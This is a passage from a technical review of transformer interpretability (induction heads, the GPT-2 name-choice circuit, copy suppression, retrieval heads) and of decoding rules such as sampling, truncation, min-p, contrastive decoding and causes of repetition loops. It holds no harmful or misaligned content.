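Here $s$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. A single head can now match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the same improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models without neurons, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

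The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms that need two layers could form at the same time. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that pass the random-token test and also do something more abstract. One attended from a French or German translation back to the English word whose translation should come next. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the same two categories.

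Copying is also spread across more heads than these examples suggest. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment that removed heads one after another, starting with those that copied least. The model's total copying ability fell almost linearly from the start, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to copying.

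### Choosing between two names

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A model can find this word by listing the names and dropping the one that occurs twice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 Small does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads.

Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task. The two percentages may be compatible, because the right name had an average probability of just 49%, so it could be more likely than "John" but less likely than a word like "the".

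Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced its output with the one it gives on a sentence with three unrelated names, which has no right answer, and fed the replacement only into the direct path to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) mattered most for "Mary". The researchers then looked for the heads that affect the queries of those three, and continued back through the model in the same way.

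| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | "to" | Second "John" | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
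| Name-mover heads (3) | "to" | "Mary" | Raise "Mary" |
| Negative name movers (2) | "to" | "Mary" | Lower "Mary" |
| Backup name movers (8) | "to" | Varies | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The name movers would copy either name. When Wang and colleagues passed names through each name mover's value and output matrices, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The choice of "Mary" therefore depends on where the name movers attend. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, "John") control this by changing the name movers' queries. When the researchers used patching to remove this effect, the name movers' attention shifted towards the first "John".

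The signal is mostly about position. Patching in a false position for the first "John" at the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. So the model mainly avoids copying from a certain place in the sentence, whatever name is there. The induction heads help to locate "John" here instead of doing their usual job, which would be to make the model write "went".

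With only the circuit's heads working normally and all the others fixed at their averages, the logit gap was still 87% of its original size. But the feed-forward blocks also ran as usual, and the model fails at the task without them. The averages came from sentences that call for a name, so they preserve that information, and the circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it expects a name.

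The circuit also fails a stricter test. If it contained every head that matters, removing some of its heads should harm the circuit and the full model equally. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the two differing by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original gap of 3.56. Other heads in the full model can evidently perform some of the same functions.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about errors. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The wrong name ranked above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" in the same place did not cause this increase.

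### Lowering the score of a copied token

Two heads attend to the right answer but lower its score. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this by examining what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The same head lowers the logit of "Mary" in the sentence about the store because the name movers are about to copy it.

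The head's weights fit this account. To find out where the head attends, the researchers built a query from each token's column in the unembedding, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the same token's key. They also checked what the head writes, and found that for 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token put it among the ten that the head lowered most.

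To measure how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they removed everything else. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowers the attended token. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

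The stripped-down version of the head recovered 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by average KL divergence from the model's usual output distribution. If ablating the head caused a divergence of 0.100, for example, the stripped-down version would cause one of 0.023. This is an unusually complete account of one component across ordinary text, though it doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given context.

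Like the entropy neurons in the last layer, this head makes the model less confident, but it does so by lowering the scores of particular tokens. It increases the entropy of the output, whereas most heads in GPT-2 Small reduce it. McDougall and colleagues also say the head reduces overconfidence, but they report that removing its direct effect changed the model from overconfident to underconfident, which would suggest that the head increases confidence.

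### Self-repair

Copy suppression also complicates ablation experiments. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because later heads made up for almost all of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution changed after the removal. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair, because they had much less to suppress when nothing was copying "Mary". Most of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to a name when the name movers are not already copying it.

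The figures below are invented to match these two proportions:

| Contribution to the gap | Normal run | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 4.0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Backup heads | 0 | 2.3 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The name movers contribute 4.0 in the normal run, but ablating them lowers the total by only 0.2. Ablation alone would therefore underestimate their direct contribution by a factor of 20. Path patching avoids this when it changes only the direct path to the logits, because the inputs to the later heads then stay the same.

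Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair by training the model to work with parts missing. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without it. The trigger for the backup heads is also unclear, since most of them hardly reacted when the researchers removed the direction for "Mary" from the signal they receive.

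### Retrieving facts from long texts

The sentence about the store has fewer than 20 words, but models often have to find a detail in thousands. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do this. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers. A head scores a hit when the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is also the token that the model is writing:

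$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{tokens of the hidden sentence that the head retrieves}}{\text{tokens in the hidden sentence}}$$

A head that retrieves nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. The researchers ran about 600 tests on each model and called a head a retrieval head if its score averaged at least 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold in models from four families, including Llama 2 and Mistral. After further training for longer texts or for chat, largely the same heads were retrieval heads.

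The score only shows that attention and output coincide, so Wu and colleagues also switched heads off. Disabling the 50 strongest retrieval heads brought every model's test result below 50 out of 100, while disabling other heads at random lowered it much less. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads disabled, a model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them disabled, the answer was still fluent but recommended something else.

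Retrieval heads also matter for chain-of-thought reasoning. Disabling them in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model hardly affected its performance on exam and mathematics questions when it answered immediately. When it reasoned in writing first, disabling them reduced its performance considerably, and it often missed information in the question. Written reasoning depends more on copying from the text because it has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps.

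In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested retrieval heads in newer models. They generated answers with and without the retrieval heads disabled, then trained the model to prefer the answers it gave with them working. If retrieval heads matter for long texts, this training should improve long-text performance more than the same procedure with other heads disabled. The table shows scores on a collection of tasks with 128,000-token inputs.

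| Model | Before training | Retrieval heads disabled | Other heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 | 47.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.73 | 45.62 | 45.48 | 45.86 |

In Llama, disabling other heads produced about a third of the gain, so only the remaining two thirds is evidence for a role specific to retrieval heads. In Qwen3, disabling random heads worked slightly better than disabling retrieval heads at this length, but no better at the four shorter ones. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads. The gains were also small in the reasoning version of Olmo 3, at under 0.7 points for every length. These results support a special role for retrieval heads in Llama 3.1, but they are weak evidence that every current model depends on a small set of them.

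### Heads that activate neurons

All the heads so far deal with tokens that are already in the text. To help produce a new word, a head can activate a neuron that promotes it, as head D did with neuron C in the tea example. Because the residual stream is a sum, each head at that position makes its own contribution to the neuron's input:

$$\text{head}_i \cdot w_u^{\text{in}}$$

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used this to connect heads with "next-token neurons", whose output vectors point strongly towards one token. In GPT-2 Large, they took the top 40 such neurons in each of the last five layers and found which 20 of 10,000 prompts activated each neuron most. They counted a head as active if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads.

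Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One helped activate the "as" neuron after "as early" and "as high", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The "number" neuron promotes the same word each time, but one head activated it for rankings, as in "debuted at number one", and another for identification, as in "passport number".

Neo and colleagues tested such descriptions by having GPT-4 explain when each head is active and then use the explanation to classify new prompts. The average score was about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so clear cases like these are not typical. GPT-4 also failed to recognise heads that, like induction heads, respond to repeated phrases.

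Ablating a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active, which supports a causal link. The drop was small, and Neo and colleagues suggest this may be because similar heads are active in the same contexts or because backup heads take over.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

Researchers dispute the common practice of reading attention weights as a list of the words that mattered. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the debate. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the most attention often changed little, while removing words with little attention sometimes changed a lot. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a pattern can still matter even if another would have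 produced the same output. They distinguished explanations that seem plausible to people from those that are faithful to what the model computes.

Attention weights alone are not enough to determine how a head affects a token's score. In GPT-2 Small, name movers and negative name movers both attend to "Mary", but name movers raise its score and negative name movers lower it. The weights are only the $\alpha_{ij}$ in the formula for a head's effect, which also depends on what the head writes. A head with a large weight on the first token may be doing almost nothing.

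Even a head's full direct effect does not explain why it attended where it did. An induction head's attention weights show which word it copies, but not which earlier head made the match possible. By the later layers, the residual stream at "Mary" also holds information from other positions, so a head that attends there may not be using the word "Mary".

Interventions can answer these questions. Patching the S-inhibition heads changed where the name mover heads attended, a causal effect that displaying the weights could not have shown. But Kadem and Zheng point out that one head may have several unrelated functions. Ablating it disrupts all of them at once, which makes it hard to isolate any one of them.

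Researchers also have to stop tracing the causes of attention at some point. Wang and colleagues traced the name movers' attention to the S-inhibition heads, but could not fully explain why those heads attend to the second "John".

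## What does theory say about the rules that turn probabilities into text?

Attention heads and neurons determine the next-token distribution, but a separate rule is needed to choose a token from it. Theory gives several reasons why searching for the most probable text is a poor rule, even if training makes good text probable. It also partly explains why crude fixes such as top-p sampling work.

### Why not output the most probable text?

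In the tea sentence, the next token is "cup", "mug" or "hat", with probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Suppose the model then writes one more token. After "cup", it gives "and" a probability of 0.30, a full stop 0.25, "with" 0.25 and "while" 0.20. After "mug", it gives "and" 0.10 and a full stop 0.90. After "hat", it gives a full stop a probability of 1.

| Two-token text | Probability | Expected share of tokens matched |
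|---|---|---|
| mug. | 0.234 | 0.353 |
| cup and | 0.212 | 0.471 |
| cup. | 0.176 | 0.575 |
| cup with | 0.176 | 0.441 |
| cup while | 0.141 | 0.423 |
| hat. | 0.035 | 0.240 |
| mug and | 0.026 | 0.249 |

Greedy choice writes "cup and", although "mug." is the most probable text.

A perfect search would find the most probable text, "mug.", which statisticians call the mode, but that isn't obviously a better output. About 70% of the texts this model would write begin with "cup". The mode begins with "mug" only because the model's probability is more concentrated on one continuation after "mug" than after "cup". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that the mode is the best choice under an all-or-nothing loss, which is 0 if the output matches the target exactly and 1 otherwise. If the target is "cup and", this loss treats "cup." as no better than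 "hat.". Such a loss suits a multiple-choice answer but not a paragraph.

Plain sampling has no such bias. It draws "mug" with probability 0.260 and then a full stop with probability 0.90, so it writes "mug." 23.4% of the time, exactly as often as the model's distribution implies. The same holds for texts of any length.

Temperature breaks this match. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them, which gives "cup and" a probability of about 0.31 and "mug." about 0.12. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts would instead keep "mug." ahead of "cup and". A low temperature therefore moves the output towards the greedy text rather than the mode.

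Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued against choosing the mode, the single most likely output, in machine translation. Their models' distributions reproduced various statistics of real translations well, but beam search, which looks for high-probability texts, produced translations that deviated from those statistics. They also found that the most likely translations have so little probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary".

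That last argument is weaker than it looks, because even an excellent long text has a very low probability. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is a bad target for translation, but looks for the reason in what causes bad modes rather than in their low probability.

Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which replaces the all-or-nothing loss with a graded one. It picks the text that is most similar, on average, to the texts the model might write:

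$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_h \sum_y P(y)\, u(h, y)$$

Here $u$ measures the similarity of two texts. In the table's last column, it is the share of positions at which they have the same token. The text "cup." scores highest because "cup" is the most common first token and the full stop is the most common second one, although "cup." is neither the greedy text nor the mode. Real programs can't sum over every text, so they sample some and choose the one most similar to the rest. A majority vote over the final answers to a maths problem is a special case, with $u = 1$ if two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

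The right rule therefore depends on the goal. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that random sampling is always right when the goal is to match the distribution over texts. It also proves that no polynomial-time rule is right for every distribution when the loss counts mismatched runs of $N$ tokens.

Greedy choice and temperature sampling are also solutions to a single problem, as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows. Both choose a distribution $q$ that balances a high average logit against spread, which we can measure by entropy:

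$$\max_q \; \sum_v q_v z_v + T\, H(q)$$

The solution is the softmax at temperature $T$. With the tea logits and $T = 1$, plain sampling scores 2.635 + 0.714 = 3.349, while always choosing "cup" scores 3. At $T = 0$ the entropy term disappears, so greedy choice scores highest. This relates the rules to each other but gives no reason to prefer one value of $T$ to another.

### Why cutting off the tail helps

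Plain sampling also reproduces the model's errors. If unsuitable tokens have 3.5% of the probability at every step, a 100-token sample avoids them all only about 3% of the time.

Part of the cause is the training loss. Aboulalaâ describes training as minimising the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model's. This divergence is infinite if the model gives "hat" zero probability when its true probability is 0.035, but only 0.036 if the model gives "hat" 0.035 when it is impossible and keeps the other two tokens in the right proportion. Training therefore favours leaving a little probability on almost every token.

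Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, identified another source of error in the unembedding, which turns $d$ numbers into one logit for each token. Imagine a table with a row for every context and a column for every token, filled with log probabilities. Its rank is the number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. The model's own table can't have a rank above $d + 1$. If the true table $A$ has a higher rank, that is, if

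$$d < \operatorname{rank}(A) - 1$$

then the model must be wrong in at least one context, however good its earlier layers are. In GPT-2 Small the limit is 769, while the true table could have a rank of up to 50,257. Nobody knows the true distribution of language, so Yang and colleagues could only offer arguments that its rank is high.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the limit with a toy model in which one token can never be the most likely. The model has $d = 1$ and three tokens, A, B and C, whose unembedding columns are the single numbers 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. Each token's logit is its number times $h$, the output of the last layer. B is therefore the most likely token when $h$ is positive, and C is the most likely when $h$ is negative. Large models could in theory have tokens like A, but earlier research found that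 they rarely do.

Finlayson and colleagues use errors of this kind to explain truncation, meaning any rule that drops the least likely tokens. Suppose the model's log probability is never more than $\delta$ below the true one. Every token then gets at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. Together, the tokens that can truly occur get at least $e^{-\delta}$ of the total, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for all the others. So a token is provably in the true support, the set of tokens with a nonzero true probability, if

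$$\hat{p}_v > 1 - e^{-\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is about 0.049. It keeps "cup" and "mug" and drops "hat".

The theorem explains why a threshold can work, but it doesn't justify the thresholds people use. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work chose fixed thresholds of about 0.0003 to 0.0009. The guarantee holds at 0.0009 only if the model never underestimates any token's probability by more than about 0.09%, which is implausible for rare tokens.

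A threshold also can't keep an unlikely token while dropping a likelier one. Finlayson and colleagues' second condition can. Training pushes the last layer's output to the point where the model's loss is lowest. If it gets there, the true distribution $p^*$ and the model's distribution $\hat{p}$ have the same average unembedding column:

$$\sum_v p^*_v\, u_v = \sum_v \hat{p}_v\, u_v$$

If no distribution with this average gives token $i$ a probability of zero, then token $i$ must be in the true support. If we also assume, as before, that no true probability is more than $e^{\delta}$ times the model's, we can prove this for more tokens. In the toy model with $h = 2.55$, the average is about 0.585, and the table uses $e^{\delta} = 1.9$.

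| Token | Column | Model's probability | Could its true probability be zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.33 | Yes, if B has 0.70 and C has 0.30 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.50 | No, because A and C can't average more than 0.55 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.17 | No, because A would need 0.78, and its limit is 0.63 |

The resulting rule rejects A but keeps C, which is about half as likely.

Finlayson and colleagues tested an approximate version of this rule on GPT-2. With strict settings, close to greedy choice, it made the output more similar to human text than an ordinary threshold did at all four model sizes, by 1.8 to 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. Using more of the unembedding's structure raised the score further, which is good evidence that the bottleneck causes some of the errors. Human judges had almost no preference at one strict setting, choosing the new rule 48% of the time and the old one 47%.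 With looser settings, neither approach was consistently better.

Even a token in the true support can be a poor choice, because real text contains typing errors and nonsense. But truncation can also cut too much. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that it systematically excludes tokens that people would choose.

Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, justify top-k sampling by assuming that the true distribution has few nonzero entries. They look for the distribution that minimizes the distance from the model's distribution plus a penalty for each token kept. When the distance is KL divergence, the best solution keeps the most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities, as top-k does. In the tea example, keeping one, two or three tokens gives divergences of 0.349, 0.036 and 0. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, the totals are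 0.449, 0.236 and 0.300, so keeping two tokens is best.

### The dispute over min-p

None of this theory shows which truncation rule is best. Min-p sampling, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues in 2024, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff in the tea example is 0.0705, so min-p keeps "cup" and "mug". Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than other rules, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

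Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the original study's data and disputed nearly all of its claims for min-p. People in that study had scored texts from three samplers, but the original paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests comparing min-p with plain and top-p sampling. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. In that test, min-p produced higher-quality text than plain sampling at a temperature of 3, which flattens the distribution so much that almost any truncation should help.

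Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, at 31 temperatures. When they tried the same number of settings for each sampler, min-p was mostly no better than the others. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study. Schaeffer and colleagues interpreted its results as showing that min-p beat the other samplers only under conditions that lowered every sampler's scores, so a user could get better text by changing the temperature instead.

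The critique shows that the evidence for min-p was poor, not that min-p never helps. When Li and colleagues took majority votes over eight answers from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K was 30.2% with plain sampling, 35.5% with top-p, 38.7% with min-p and 39.2% with a fixed threshold of 0.05. For any one distribution, top-k, top-p, min-p and a fixed threshold all keep some number of the most likely tokens and differ only in how many. A study that doesn't make the samplers equally strict may be comparing their settings rather than the rules. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) therefore treats comparing decoding rules as a measurement problem.

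Li and colleagues also question whether min-p and similar rules should allow more tokens when the model's confidence is low. On maths problems, sampling only at the least confident steps didn't improve the majority answer and added few new answers. Low confidence may mean that several continuations are good, as in a story, or that the model can't identify the right one. The shape of a single distribution doesn't distinguish these cases.

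### Subtracting a weaker model

Truncation never changes the order of the tokens it keeps. Contrastive decoding does. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, start from the observation that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones. They score each token by how much more likely it is under a large "expert" model than under a small "amateur":

$$\text{score}(v) = \ln p_{\text{expert}}(v) - \ln p_{\text{amateur}}(v)$$

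A token is eligible only if the expert gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's top token, which is the same filter as min-p. Without this filter, the rule can choose nonsense. In one context, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur gave it so much less that it had the highest score. The filter also keeps the rule from rejecting obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score is almost zero, but it is still chosen because no other token is eligible.

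Human judges preferred the resulting text to top-p samples for coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse, with experts of 1.5 and 13 billion parameters. Li and colleagues explain this as removing the amateur's bad habits. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a more precise account. They write the combined logit as

$$z_{\text{expert}} - \tfrac{1}{T}\, z_{\text{amateur}} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)\left[z_{\text{expert}} + \frac{z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{amateur}}}{T - 1}\right]$$

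where $T$ is the amateur's temperature and must be above 1. If a token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, the part in square brackets is the logit of a larger model that nobody has trained. For an expert with 6.9 billion parameters, an amateur with 70 million and $T = 2$, the imaginary model has about 680 billion.

A straight line eventually overshoots, which leads to a prediction. Suppose a question has the obvious answer "bees" and the odder answer "invertebrates", with these invented logits and $T = 2$:

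| Answer | Amateur | Expert | Imaginary larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Invertebrates | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Both real models give "bees" a higher probability than "invertebrates", but the rule picks "invertebrates" because its logit rose faster. The filter doesn't remove "invertebrates", because the expert gives it 13.5% of the probability it gives "bees". Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness".

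Their experiments support the prediction. They built a variant that fits curves to probabilities from models of several sizes, so that probabilities that are already high stay high. On one set of science questions, the variant did no better than contrastive decoding when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also included the relevant facts, which made the answer much more obvious, contrastive decoding lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) only from the expert's 5.70 to 5.69, while the variant lowered it to 5.02. The theory doesn't cover all of the original results, however, because Li and colleagues used amateur temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

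*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier layer of the expert model as the amateur. It applies the unembedding to that layer, as the logit lens does, and subtracts the resulting log probabilities from the final ones. At each token, it uses the candidate layer whose output differs most from the final output. In the paper's example, the right answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer while "Olympia" rises in the later ones, so the subtraction favours "Olympia".

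On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised one of LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice scores from 40.6 to 63.8. On a stricter score that counts only the top choice, LLaMA-33B did slightly worse with DoLa. DoLa had small effects on GSM8K accuracy, from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 2.8. Ordinary contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5 to 8 points.

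DoLa's success is only weak evidence that late layers add facts. The logit lens is a poor guide to what early layers contain, so some of the difference between layers may come from the lens. In their validation tests for TruthfulQA, however, Chuang and colleagues always selected candidates from the upper layers, where the lens is more reliable.

### Reasoning that greedy choice hides

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found that greedy decoding can hide an ability the model has. They gave Google's PaLM-2 Large, before any instruction training, plain questions with no request to reason. They tried each of the ten most likely first tokens, instead of only the top one, and continued greedily from each.

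When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the model answered "odd" under greedy decoding. When it started from the fourth most likely token instead, it answered "1964, an even year", which is right. Once the year is in the text, the model can use it to work out the answer.

To choose among the ten texts, Wang and Zhou measured the gap between the top two probabilities at each token of the final answer and averaged it:

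$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\text{answer}|} \sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

The gap was 0.117 for the greedy answer about Cage and 0.949 for the answer that gave the year first. On the first 100 problems in GSM8K, greedy choice solved 44%. Of the ten texts, picking the one with the largest gap solved 72%, while picking the most probable one solved 37%, which is direct evidence against aiming for the most probable text.

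Ordinary sampling doesn't find these texts reliably, because the first token usually starts a direct answer. On all of GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 9.9% with greedy choice, 12.9% with a majority vote over ten samples and 25.1% with Wang and Zhou's method. But PaLM-2 Large scored 63.2% with the method and 75.1% when prompted to reason instead, and it struggled to produce correct reasoning for synthetic tasks with three or more steps. Instruction training also reduced the method's gain for Mistral-7B, from 15.2 points to 7.0. A reasoning model already starts with a chain of thought, so the method should help it even less.

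Token probabilities in greedy text may also indicate when chain of thought would help. Liu, Xu and Li (2025), in *Token Signature*, averaged these probabilities over all the questions in a test and predicted that chain of thought would improve accuracy if the average rose rather than fell over the first 50 tokens. The predictions were right in 89.2% of cases across four models. For one model, they were right on 13 of 14 tests, while always predicting no improvement would have been right on nine.

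### What the rules reveal about the network

Most of these rules use only the network's output probabilities. Two networks with identical probabilities but completely different neurons would produce the same text under greedy choice, top-p sampling or minimum Bayes risk decoding. A rule's success is therefore not evidence about which heads or neurons produced those probabilities.

Some of what looks like reasoning ability in a model's test scores depends on the rule that turns its probabilities into text. In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) left a language model's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on to choose the temperature at each token. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by up to 10.2% over the best fixed setting.

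The softmax bottleneck concerns only the last step of the network. It limits which distributions the model can produce, but it does not explain why the earlier layers produced a particular one.

Wang and Zhou's result shows that the model gives a reasonable probability to a first token that leads to correct reasoning, but not that the network had already computed Cage's birth year when it answered "odd". Each branch adds different tokens to the text, so the layers compute something different from then on. To find out whether the year was already present in the greedy run, researchers would have to examine the network's activations before it answered.

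## Why do models get stuck repeating themselves?

Repetition is the one failure that researchers have studied through decoding rules, attention heads and neurons. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue a story about unicorns in the Andes using beam search, and it wrote "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule and counted a passage as stuck if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase.

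| Source of the text | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 28.94% |
| Top-k with k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Top-k with k = 40 | 0.78% |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% |
| People | 0.28% |

Text sampled directly from a model's probabilities gets stuck in loops about as rarely as human writing does, so the loops depend heavily on the decoding rule. But the network also contributes, because greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token and can repeat a phrase only if the network keeps ranking that phrase's tokens first.

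### Each repeat makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated, which held for most phrases they tried, including random ones. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They fed it the same sentence 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

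One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With further copies, the average probability and the share of tokens that ranked first both kept rising, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It was stronger for sentences that were already likely before any repetition, which are the kind that greedy choice produces. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) repeated the test with a sentence about a cemetery, and the probabilities quickly rose until another copy was almost certain.

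A small rise in each token's probability greatly raises the probability of the whole sentence. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, all with the same probability. In the last column, we assume that the probability stops rising.

| Probability of each token | Chance of one more full copy | Expected number of further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.5 |
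| 0.999 | 99% | 99 |

Greedy choice would repeat the sentence forever in every row, because a token with a probability above 0.5 always ranks first. Plain sampling would soon leave the loop in the first two rows but not in the last. A low temperature makes leaving harder. If one other token has the remaining 0.1 probability in the second row, a temperature of 0.5 raises each repeated token's probability from 0.9 to 0.988, and the chance of repeating the whole sentence again from 35% to 88%. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 can't leave the loop once every token in it has a probability of at least 0.95, because it then excludes all alternatives. Sampling rules therefore work mainly by preventing loops from getting established.

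Training can also weaken self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that taught it to lower the probability of each new copy. The model then repeated itself much less, and its perplexity on ordinary text did not get worse.

### Induction heads in a loop

An induction head copies whatever followed the current token the last time that token appeared, so each repetition of a sentence gives it more to match. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, propose that these heads come to outweigh the other heads in determining the output. They asked five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a word between 2 and 512 times. When the target was high, the models usually wrote far too many copies, and some continued until they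 reached the length limit.

The researchers used activation patching on random tokens to measure how much of the right token's logit each head could restore, and classed the top 2% of heads as induction heads. They then tracked these heads' share of the total effect:

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{induction}} |I_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |I_h|}$$

Here $I_h$ is the effect of patching head $h$. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose steeply while the model repeated a word and stayed fairly low while it answered exam questions. Entropy fell as the repetition went on. These results show that the induction heads' dominance accompanies repetition, but not that it causes it. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't establish causation either, because it assumes that the induction heads' logits outweigh all the others.

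Weakening the induction heads provides better evidence. Wang and colleagues divided each head's output by $\log(t+2)$, where $t$ is the number of tokens generated so far. The model no longer kept generating until it reached the length limit, and perplexity on general writing tasks rose only from 2.21 to 2.25.

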